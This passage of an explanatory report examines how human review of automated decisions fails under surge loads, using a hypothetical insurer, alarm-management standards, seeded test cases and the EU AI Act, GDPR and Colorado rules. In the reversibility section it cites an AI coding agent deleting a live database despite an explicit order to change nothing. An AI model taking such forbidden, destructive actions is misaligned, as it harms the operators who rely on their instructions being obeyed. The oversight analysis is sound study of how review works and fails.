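| Saketos and colleagues | Number waiting | Always right | Stable |
| Lykouris and Weng | Number of the same type waiting | Always right, but their number varies | Volume and mix vary, while the harmfulness of each type is stable |
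| FALCON | Cases reviewed in the session | Simulated, with accuracy that depends on workload | Stable |
| EDA-L2D | Time and recent correctness | Mostly simulated, with accuracy that changes over time | Stable |

One defence of relaxing the threshold is that waiting also does harm. A stationary driverless car can block an ambulance, and Waymo responded to its San Francisco backlog by making its vehicles request confirmation less often. If the holding cost reflects such harm, accepting a 20 percent chance of error may be the better choice, provided the 20 percent estimate is accurate.

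That assumption is safest when the queue has grown for reasons unrelated to the data. If two reviewers are ill, or twice as many ordinary claims arrive, the scores mean the same as they did the day before. Lykouris and Weng simulated this kind of backlog by cutting the number of reviewers from nine to two. The abstention rate helps to distinguish it from a backlog caused by a change in the data. If reviewers receive 80 claims an hour because 2,000 arrived and the system passed on the usual 4 percent, relaxing the threshold is reasonable. If only 1,000 arrived and the system passed on 8 percent, the insurer should find out why the scores fell before it accepts more of them.

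The insurer could also base the pessimistic estimate on only the latest 200 reviews at each level of confidence, so that a fall in accuracy would show up sooner. But the system would then defer more claims in ordinary times, because it would assume an accuracy of 83 percent where 1,000 reviews would have supported 90 percent. It would keep deferring such claims until about a dozen were waiting.

A ceiling limits how far the threshold can move. Suppose the insurer never lets the system accept an answer with more than a 15 percent estimated chance of error. The break-even chance then rises with the queue until ten claims are waiting, and stays at 15 percent after that. In the busy hour, 40 claims exceed this ceiling, and the team can review them all. If the ceiling were 8 percent, 80 claims would exceed it, and the backlog would again grow by 30 an hour.

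A strict ceiling can thus bring back the saturation that a queue-aware threshold is meant to prevent. The operator then needs a way to stop, either by leaving claims undecided or by accepting no new ones. None of the four models includes this option, because each requires a person or the machine to decide every case.

The ceiling also applies to estimated risk, so it gives little protection if the estimates are wrong. To enforce it, the insurer has to keep checking some of the answers it accepts, even when the queue is long. The most useful ones to check are those that the system accepted only because the threshold had moved. Suppose reviewers check 20 answers from the group with an estimated 10 percent chance of error, which takes four hours at five an hour, and the insurer halts automatic decisions on these claims if they find five or more errors. If the estimate is correct, the insurer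 has a 4 percent chance of halting needlessly. If the true chance of error has risen to 30 percent, it has a 76 percent chance of catching the increase.

Confident errors take longer to find because they are spread among many more claims. Suppose the insurer checks 40 randomly chosen accepted claims a day and halts if two or more are wrong. If the error rate among accepted claims rises from 1 to 5 percent, the insurer has a 60 percent chance of halting on the first day. While the rate stays at 1 percent, the same rule would cause a false alarm on about 6 percent of days, or roughly once every three working weeks.

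## What to do when cases exceed capacity, and how to detect token review

When the system sends the insurer's reviewers 80 claims an hour, they have time for only 50. If nobody has decided in advance what happens to the other 30, the reviewers will decide for themselves, either by letting the queue grow or by rushing their reviews.

### Options for the overflow

| Option | Who bears the cost | When it is safe | How it fails |
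|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the cases | People waiting for an answer | Delay does little harm | The backlog outlasts the surge |
| Apply a safe default | Whoever the default goes against | The operator can reverse it, and the opposite mistake is worse | People who never appeal stay wronged |
| Accept the machine's answer and audit it later | People affected by its errors | Errors are reversible and the scores still reliable | Nobody finds time for the audit |
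| Use a second automated check | People affected by errors both systems make | The two systems fail on different cases | They share a blind spot |
| Call in reserve staff | The operator, and whoever needed the reserves' usual work | The reserves are in practice | They arrive late or make beginners' mistakes |
| Narrow the service | Customers who lose it or wait longer | The operator can tell which cases cause the surge | The problem spreads to other cases |
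| Stop | Everyone who relies on the system | Standing still is safe | Work already under way still needs people |

Holding cases keeps reviews careful only if managers don't push reviewers to clear the queue. Naito proposes a cap, K, on the total time reviewers spend in each period, such as 100 hours a week. If the backlog needs Q hours of review and new cases add A hours, the next backlog is max(0, Q + A − K). The insurer's team has 40 hours of review time a day, but a day at 80 claims an hour brings 64 hours of work, so the backlog grows by 24 hours. Naito points out that the cap limits the reviewers' load but not the backlog or the delay.

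Accepting answers for later audit may only postpone the work. Suppose reviewers take the 50 riskiest claims each hour and the system settles the other 30, each with a 10 percent chance of error. After eight hours, the system has settled 240 claims and made about 24 mistakes. Auditing all 240 would take 24 hours of reviewer time, as much as reviewing them before they were settled. Auditing a random 40 would take four hours and find about four mistakes. That is enough for a rough check on the estimated error rate, but it leaves about 20 mistakes uncorrected.

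A second automated check helps to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI models and two commercial review tools on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would matter to the insurer because each one creates another review.

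Different models' errors often overlap, which limits how many mistakes a second model can catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of programs written by 12 AI models, in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. If a second model caught 70 percent of the insurer's 24 mistakes, about seven would remain. If the two models shared a blind spot covering half of the mistakes, the second would catch only about eight (70 percent of the other 12), leaving about 16. Such a blind spot is likely after a storm if both models learned from claims made in calmer weather.

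An automated reviewer may also skip the check. In an experiment from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written drafts, some with one wrong financial figure. It could look up the true figures one line at a time. In almost every review it looked up either all of them or none, switching near the point where the costs in its prompt made checking worthwhile. An operator who understated the error rate in the prompt could therefore turn off the check unintentionally.

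Reserve staff are the only option that adds careful reviews, and their value depends on how quickly they start. If five reserves join the insurer's team two hours into the surge, 60 claims are waiting. The ten reviewers can complete 100 claims an hour, 20 more than arrive, so they clear the backlog in three hours. If the reserves start after eight hours, 240 claims are waiting and the team needs 12 hours to clear them.

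If the insurer barred its system from deciding storm claims, reviewers would get more claims. To reduce their work, it has to narrow what it promises customers, for example by telling them that storm claims will take two weeks. Pausing a service, as Waymo did in San Francisco, still leaves the requests already in the queue.

### Reversible decisions and urgent ones

If a case is urgent but reversible, delay is the main danger, so a default or the machine's answer is acceptable until a person is free. For example, a platform can hide a threatening post at once and restore it the next day. If a case is irreversible but can wait, the operator should hold it for a reviewer, because the main danger is a wrong decision. An insurer should hold a settlement that would permanently close a large injury claim, since it can usually wait. If a case is both urgent and irreversible, neither waiting nor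 guessing is safe, so the operator needs reserve reviewers or has to keep the system out of situations that produce such cases.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that an accountable person define in advance a class of actions the machine may take at speed. The organisation must be able to reverse each of these actions soon enough, and people audit them afterwards. Any other action waits for approval, and if it can't wait, the machine may not take it. To show why reversibility matters, the paper cites an AI coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 despite an explicit order to change nothing. A stored copy made it possible to recover the data. Tony Garcia, head of information and security at the financial technology company Infineo, describes a similar division in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* (2026). He uses AI agents built on different models to check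 other agents' routine work and keeps people for consequential or irreversible decisions.

A decision that is reversible in principle can still do lasting harm. An insurer can reopen a wrongly denied claim only if someone notices the mistake, and a customer who gives up will never report it.

### When moderators went home in 2020

YouTube and Facebook both lost much of their review capacity in the spring of 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic kept moderators at home. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (YouTube, 2020) describes two options. The company could remove only as many videos as its remaining reviewers could check, which would be accurate but leave harmful videos online. Or it could let its software remove more videos without review, including some that broke no rule. YouTube chose the second. The table combines YouTube's reversal rates with removals from Tubefilter (2020)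 and appeals from MyJoyOnline (2020). The last row is calculated from the two rows above it.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos restored on appeal | about 41,000 | about 163,000 |

Removals nearly doubled and successful appeals quadrupled. But uploaders appealed fewer than 3 percent of removals in either quarter, so these figures are weak evidence of how many removals were wrong. Restored videos made up 1.4 percent of second-quarter removals. If half of the other removals had also been mistakes, more than five million videos would have been wrongly removed. The true share was probably well below half, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Rechecking a random sample of 400 removals would have given the error rate to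 within about five percentage points.

To limit the harm, YouTube assigned extra staff to appeals and mostly did not issue strikes, its formal penalties, for videos that no person had reviewed. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety than for other categories, and removals in those two categories more than tripled.

Facebook's results varied with how much each kind of moderation depended on people. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) reports that the company acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter, up from 9.6 million, after improving and extending its automation. Finding posts about suicide and self-injury relied heavily on reviewers, and the number acted on fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). That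 number had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, mostly before the reviewers went home, so their absence may not explain the whole decline.

Facebook could not always offer appeals during this period. It also could not estimate how much nudity and graphic violence users were seeing, because it had prioritized removing harmful posts over some of its measurements. It therefore knew least about its errors while its software was making more of the decisions. Before a surge begins, an operator can reserve some review time for audits to avoid this.

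### Fewer reviews from the same information

Some of the overflow may be the same question asked many times. Engineers at Sizewell, a British nuclear power station, had this problem with alarms, so they set up one main alarm for each group of related alarms and let operators "shelve" an alarm that kept repeating, which removed it from the list. Without these measures there would have been about 6,500 alarms a day, according to a paper for an Institution of Electrical Engineers colloquium. The engineers also followed a rule of "one cause, one alarm", which let them cut the alarms for four duplicate sets of reactor protection equipment from 696 to 233.

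Suppressing repeat alerts reduces their number without making the remaining alerts more accurate. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so a patient whose score stayed high for eight hours could set off 32 alerts. The researchers calculated that if each alert silenced later ones for the same patient for eight hours, there would be substantially fewer alerts, but most would still be false.

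Silencing repeat alerts for longer would not have solved this. At thresholds that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 74 and 87 percent of the patients who set off an alert never developed sepsis, even when the researchers counted each patient only once. Silencing also makes the first alert more important. At Emory Healthcare, half of the correct first alerts came less than two hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, so staff who dismissed one would have received no second alert in time. A safer rule would end the silence early if the patient's score rose sharply.

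For deferred cases, the equivalent of "one cause, one alarm" is to decide a new type of case once, as a policy. Suppose 40 of the 80 claims an hour depend on whether the insurance covers food spoiled in a power cut. A senior reviewer can settle the question and write a rule, and the other reviewers then only have to check that each claim fits it. The other 40 claims take 240 of the team's 300 minutes an hour, so each check has to take less than a minute and a half to prevent saturation.

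A wrong rule would affect 320 claims in an eight-hour day, but it would be easier to correct than 320 separate misjudgements if the insurer had recorded which claims it decided under the rule. Reviewers should still examine a few of these claims in full, in case some differ in ways the rule does not account for.

### Alarm limits in the process industries

Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with too many alerts for decades. Staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion and fires there on 24 July 1994, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute.

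The main guides to alarm management are ISA-18.2 (an American standard), IEC 62682 (an international standard) and EEMUA 191 (from an association of equipment users). The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles their limits.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
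| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms active for an extended period, such as 24 hours | Under 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

Since the IChemE Safety Centre compiled these figures, IEC has published a new version of *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), and EEMUA has published a fourth edition of its guide (2024).

The average of one alarm per ten minutes reflects the time an operator needs to assess a problem, act and see the plant respond. Operators may manage ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time, but only if the alarms are simple, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering.

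The insurer's reviewers each receive 1.3 claims per ten minutes in an ordinary hour and 2.7 in the surge, and the surge rate would count as poor under the IChemE Safety Centre's alarm limits. The match with those limits is a coincidence, because a control-room operator also has a plant to run while a reviewer only reviews. The Centre warns that even other industries with alarms need to recalibrate the limits. The method of setting them is more useful to the insurer than the numbers, because it starts from how long a proper response takes, sets a limit per person and measures upsets separately from normal running. HSE adds that every alarm should have a defined response and that operators should have enough time to carry it out. A deferred case with no question for the reviewer to answer would not meet HSE's standard.

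The share of time spent in a flood is also a measure worth copying. If the insurer's team is saturated on two of its 20 working days a month, that share is 10 percent. The separate limits for the start and end of a flood are worth copying too. A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends only when the rate falls below five. An insurer that used one limit for both could switch its overflow plan on and off repeatedly.

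### Signs that the queue is saturated

The age of the oldest waiting case is probably the simplest warning. Normally, about one in 270 of the insurer's claims waits more than half an hour. At 80 claims an hour, the age of the oldest waiting claim grows by about 22 minutes every hour, so it passes half an hour after about 80 minutes. The average wait for completed reviews reacts more slowly because it leaves out claims that are still waiting.

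Utilisation is informative only if the operator calculates it from the time a careful review takes. If the reviewers hurry through the surge, their actual times give a utilisation of 1.0 instead of 1.6, and the queue may barely grow, so the main sign of saturation is shorter reviews.

Operators should also count abandoned reviews, which a reviewer opens and returns to the queue without a decision. These take up time but don't add to the count of completed reviews, and a sudden increase may mean that the new cases are beyond the reviewers' training. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the possible failures of AI agents. This is a reason to have these measures trigger the overflow plan automatically.

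### Why high agreement proves nothing by itself

A manager who suspects rubber-stamping may first check how often reviewers agree with the machine, but the right level of agreement depends on how often the machine is correct.

| Machine's answers that are right | What the reviewer does | Agreement | Machine errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Corrects every error | 98% | 100% |
| 98% | Overrides one answer in 50 at random | 98% | 2% |
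| 75% | Catches 90% of errors | 77.5% | 90% |
| 75% | Approves everything | 100% | 0% |

In the first two rows, a perfect reviewer and one who picks answers at random have the same agreement rate. An agreement rate is suspicious only when it is higher than the machine's accuracy can justify, as in the last row. Needless abstentions also raise the rate, even when reviewers work the same way. If these abstentions double the insurer's queue, the same careful reviewer's agreement rate rises from 77.5 to about 89 percent.

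*Habituation at the Gate* suggests showing reviewers how their approval rates change over time, alongside later defects, and limiting any one person's share of the reviews. It also suggests auditing long runs of approvals, though how unusual a run is depends on the machine's accuracy. A careful reviewer of the insurer's claims would agree with the machine 20 times in a row less than 1 percent of the time. If the machine were right on 98 percent of claims, that would happen about two-thirds of the time.

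Review times can reveal token review directly, but averages hide it. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on half the claims and 11 minutes 40 seconds on the rest averages six minutes. The manager should look at the whole distribution, especially the share of reviews shorter than the time it takes to open and read the documents. Even then, a short review can be sound if the claim is simple, and a long one may include time spent on other things.

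### Seeded cases

The most direct test for token review is to place cases with known answers in the queue and count how many errors reviewers catch. Airports have long done this by projecting images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners at one European airport detected 88 percent of these images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if they score below a minimum.

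Such scores are too high if people can recognise the planted cases. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they found 34 percent unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. The proportion was 65 percent for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 percent for those projected onto bags. The insurer could avoid most of this problem by taking real claims in which it had later found an error and reusing them with new names and dates. It would have to make sure that it didn't pay out on the planted claims.

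Seeded cases can also change how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a T among Ls. A T appeared in only 10 percent of ordinary trials, and people tend to miss rare targets. Students found more of the Ts in the 250 ordinary trials when the researchers added 50 trials that each contained a T and were followed by feedback. When students had to look for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added trials. If the insurer seeded only forged receipts, its reviewers might get better at spotting forgeries but no better at spotting inflated repair bills, and their scores would overstate their overall skill. Litvak's results suggest including some claims that are missing a necessary document.

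A small number of seeded cases gives a very uncertain result. Suppose that a reviewer catches 18 of 20 seeded errors. The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval is the detection rate, p, at which a result this good or better would occur only 2.5 percent of the time:

190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.025

This gives p = 0.68, and the matching calculation for the upper end gives 0.99, so the reviewer may be catching anywhere from 68 to 99 percent of errors. If the reviewer had caught 180 of 200 errors, the range would be 85 to 94 percent.

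A pass mark of 18 out of 20 seeded errors would be unfair and unreliable. A careful reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors would fail about a third of the time, and a hurried one who catches 76 percent would pass 11 percent of the time. If the insurer seeds one error an hour across the team, utilisation rises only from 0.80 to 0.82, but each reviewer needs 12 or 13 working days to see 20 seeded errors. The team sees 200 in five weeks, so the insurer can judge the team long before it can judge individual reviewers.

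### A surge drill

An operator can test its overflow plan in advance. On a quiet morning, the insurer could add 40 old claims an hour to the usual 40 for two hours, without telling the reviewers which are which. Of these 80 old claims, 20 would be ones the system had got wrong. The person running the drill records when the first warning appears, who responds to it, how long the reserves take to start and which claims the overflow plan selects. The drill should also check whether someone on duty has the authority to stop automatic decisions, and how long it takes to stop them.

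If no reserves arrive and the reviewers keep their usual pace, they complete 100 claims in the two hours, about half of them real. This leaves a backlog of about 30 real claims, which the team can clear in about three hours once the insurer removes the old claims. The insurer should end the drill early if a real claim comes close to its deadline.

The reviewers may instead speed up, and the insurer can use the 20 known errors to check whether they miss more. If they catch only ten, their detection rate under load is between 27 and 73 percent, clearly below the 90 percent of a careful review. If they catch 15, the rate could be between 51 and 91 percent, and the insurer would have to combine several drills to know whether the reviewers had become less careful.

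## What the EU AI Act and other laws require of human review

The EU AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and new rules in Colorado and California all attach legal consequences to whether human review is genuine. None of them requires the insurer's surge drill or limits how many cases a reviewer may handle. Their criteria for review mostly concern the reviewer's training, authority and access to evidence, and only Colorado's rules also refer to the reviewer's time.

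### Which systems the AI Act covers, and when

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI built into certain regulated products and systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For insurance, Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so the requirement probably wouldn't apply to the hypothetical insurer's claims software. It would apply to software that priced life insurance and passed doubtful applications to the same five reviewers.

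The duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation came into force less than a week before that date. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The amendments mainly moved deadlines and kept the Act's risk-based approach, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

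The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish technical standards that were still pending in July 2026. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The Act also requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including human oversight. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* adds that the Commission must publish guidance for products that sectoral laws already regulate. A standard or guideline could include workload figures, which the Act lacks.

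### Duties of providers and deployers

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. An insurer that buys its software is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both a provider and a deployer.

Article 15 sets obligations for the provider. Its fourth paragraph, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. It may, but need not, use technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, describes a fail-safe plan as a way for the system to safely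 interrupt its operation when something goes wrong or it leaves predetermined limits.

Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe stop. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a weak requirement, since knowing what a deferral meant did not protect the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. Oversight must be commensurate with the system's risk, autonomy and context, and *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for scaling it.

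Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to believe that it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when people follow the instructions. But the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

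These three articles set a number of reviewers in only one case. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that picks out faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border authorities. The rule doubles the number of checks per match but does not limit how many matches each person handles in an hour, so two people who spend five seconds each would meet the two-person requirement. Article 13 requires providers to specify in their instructions the computing and hardware resources a system needs and to describe the oversight measures, but not to state how many people those measures require.

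### A fallback that fails in a surge

The Act does not mention case volumes, so any conclusion about surges is an inference. Suppose the life insurance software goes from passing on 40 applications an hour, which the five reviewers can examine properly, to 80, which is too many for them.

One can reasonably argue that this arrangement breaks the Act. Article 14 requires effective oversight while the system is in use, which includes the busy hours. The "necessary support" in Article 26 would mean little if it did not include enough time to read a file. Under Article 15, a provider that relies on reviewers as the backup for uncertain cases should expect them to get more work when the data change, and reviewers who can't handle that extra work add little resilience.

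The wording also supports the opposite view. Article 15 makes redundancy optional and calls it technical, so the term may not cover a team of reviewers. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system but does not require them to examine every case, so a supervisor who can halt the software might satisfy it even with 240 applications waiting. Article 26 leaves staffing largely to the deployer. A long queue also does not necessarily endanger anyone's rights, and an applicant may be better off with a late decision than a hasty one.

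The Act probably does not oblige the insurer to employ enough reviewers to handle the peak in abstentions. It more plausibly obliges the provider to warn that abstentions can rise sharply. The insurer would then have to notice any such rise and give someone the authority and means to stop automatic processing. Rushing reviews would be the hardest response to defend, because the insurer would be claiming oversight that its reviewers had no time to carry out. No court has applied these duties yet, since they do not start until December 2027.

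### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

The GDPR already applies, and it covers claims as well as life insurance. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A refusal to pay a claim would probably qualify. A company may still automate such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

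Europe's data protection authorities said in guidelines revised in 2018 that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result does not count. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

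The insurer's system settles 960 claims an hour with no person involved, so any significant refusals among them fall under Article 22. The 40 deferred claims fall outside it only if the reviewers really decide them. If reviewers confirm the system's tentative answers within seconds during a surge, those decisions may count as solely automated too. This is again an inference, because neither the article nor the guidelines set a minimum review time.

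The right to human intervention also creates work. Suppose the system refuses 100 of its 960 claims an hour and one in ten of those customers asks for a person to review the decision. The reviewers then receive ten cases an hour on top of the usual 40, which takes up all their spare capacity, so any backlog left by a surge would never clear.

### Colorado's rules on time and authority

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people in fields such as hiring, lending and insurance. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes from the rules that the attorney general adopted under the Act on 19 November 2026.

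The rules presume that a tool's score, ranking or recommendation about a person influenced a decision if the company looked at it before or while deciding. The company can rebut this presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed "substantial information" other than the output, and had the "time reasonably necessary", authority and expertise to do so. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence, but it is weak on its own because overriding outputs at random would also produce such decisions.

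Review time therefore helps determine whether the law's duties apply to a tool, but the law does not oblige a company to give every reviewer enough time. For the insurer, whether the duties apply could change during the day. Reviewers who see the system's tentative answer but spend six minutes on the documents might rebut the presumption at 10 a.m. but not at 3 p.m., when they have less than four minutes per claim. If the screen showed no answer or score, the presumption might not arise for deferred claims at all. Both points are inferences from the quoted text.

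In Colorado, a person can also ask for meaningful human review after a decision goes against them, if a covered tool materially influenced it. The company must provide the review "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, the statute requires a trained reviewer who has authority to change the decision, considers the primary evidence, understands the system's limits and does not default to its output. Staney reports that the adopted rules give the company 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to complete the review. AI "may not assist", so a company short of reviewers could not use a second model to get through these requests.

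A 45-day limit gives little protection against a surge that lasts hours. If the requests joined a queue that grew by 30 cases an hour, and the insurer's five reviewers took cases in order, the surge would have to last more than ten weeks before anyone waited 45 days.

The attorney general's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), listed factors for judging whether review is "commercially reasonable". They included the harm to the person, whether the company can reverse it, the company's size and capacity, and the availability of qualified reviewers. A company that had hired too few reviewers could have cited the shortage as a reason to refuse. But the draft put the burden of proof on the company and presumed that review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need,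 such as housing. The adopted version also specifies when companies can decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

In one example from the draft, a shop's software refused a customer a credit card, and the reviewer checked only that the software had worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the limit. This could count as a "meaningful" review under the draft, which did not require the reviewer to examine the underlying evidence.

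California's rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, apply only if a system makes a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes a three-part test of that involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

| | Authority to disagree | Evidence beyond the machine's output | Enough time |
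|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required | Not explicit | Not mentioned |
| GDPR guidelines | Required | All the relevant data | Not mentioned |
| California | Required | Any other relevant information | Not mentioned |
| Colorado, to rebut the presumption | Considered | "Substantial information" | Considered |

Colorado's rules may have little effect at first. Staney reported on 3 December that they were not yet final, and that a court had suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. The attorney general's office has indicated that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of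 the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement was not binding, and asked for at least 12 months to comply.

### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that rules like these protect anyone. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggested that they could not. He argued that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and by letting vendors and agencies shift the blame for errors to the people overseeing the algorithms.

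One possible reply is that the policies fail because they are vague. Any insurer can produce a certificate showing that its reviewers are trained, but it is much harder to show that they catch 90 percent of deliberately planted errors during the busiest hour of the month. An insurer that was required to meet that standard and could not would have to reduce its automation or add staff. Regulators already set measurable duties elsewhere. Airline pilots must have made recent landings, and California sets a 30-second limit for answering emergency officials' calls about driverless vehicles.

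This reply answers part of the criticism by replacing the assumption that people can oversee the system with a test of whether they do. That is close to Green's demand that agencies produce evidence for any oversight they propose. But the insurer's reviewers could pass every test while the system made 48 confident errors an hour on claims they never saw. A duty to audit the accepted claims as well would expose those errors. Neither the tests nor the audits would settle whether an organisation should use the system at all, a choice that Green wants government agencies to justify and submit for public approval before they adopt an algorithm.

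### Evidence an auditor could request

An auditor can ask for much of the relevant evidence now, even where no law specifies it. For Article 15 of the Act, Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists documented error rates and limits, and reports of tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. A test at double the usual abstention rate would be a natural addition to that list. Colorado's August draft required companies to keep several of the other records in the table for each review a consumer requested.

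| Evidence | What it could reveal | Closest legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at higher abstention rates | Whether the provider prepared for surges | AI Act, Article 15, by inference |
| Arrivals, reviewers on duty and backlog for each hour | Whether reviewers had enough time | AI Act, Article 26, by inference; Colorado's time test |
| Start and end time of each review | Reviews too short to include reading the file | Colorado draft, which required timestamps |
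| Reviewers' training and written authority | Whether they could disagree | AI Act, Article 26; GDPR guidelines; Colorado draft |
| Documents available and reasons given | Whether they considered more than the output | GDPR guidelines; Colorado draft |
| Results of seeded cases and surge drills | Whether they catch errors under load | None explicit |
| Record of who can stop the system, and past stops | Whether the stop works in practice | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |

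The AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, if those logs are under their control. The logs may not show when a reviewer opened a file or how many colleagues were on duty, so the insurer would have to record that separately. Monthly totals can hide days when reviewers were overloaded, so the auditor, not the insurer, should choose which hours to examine.
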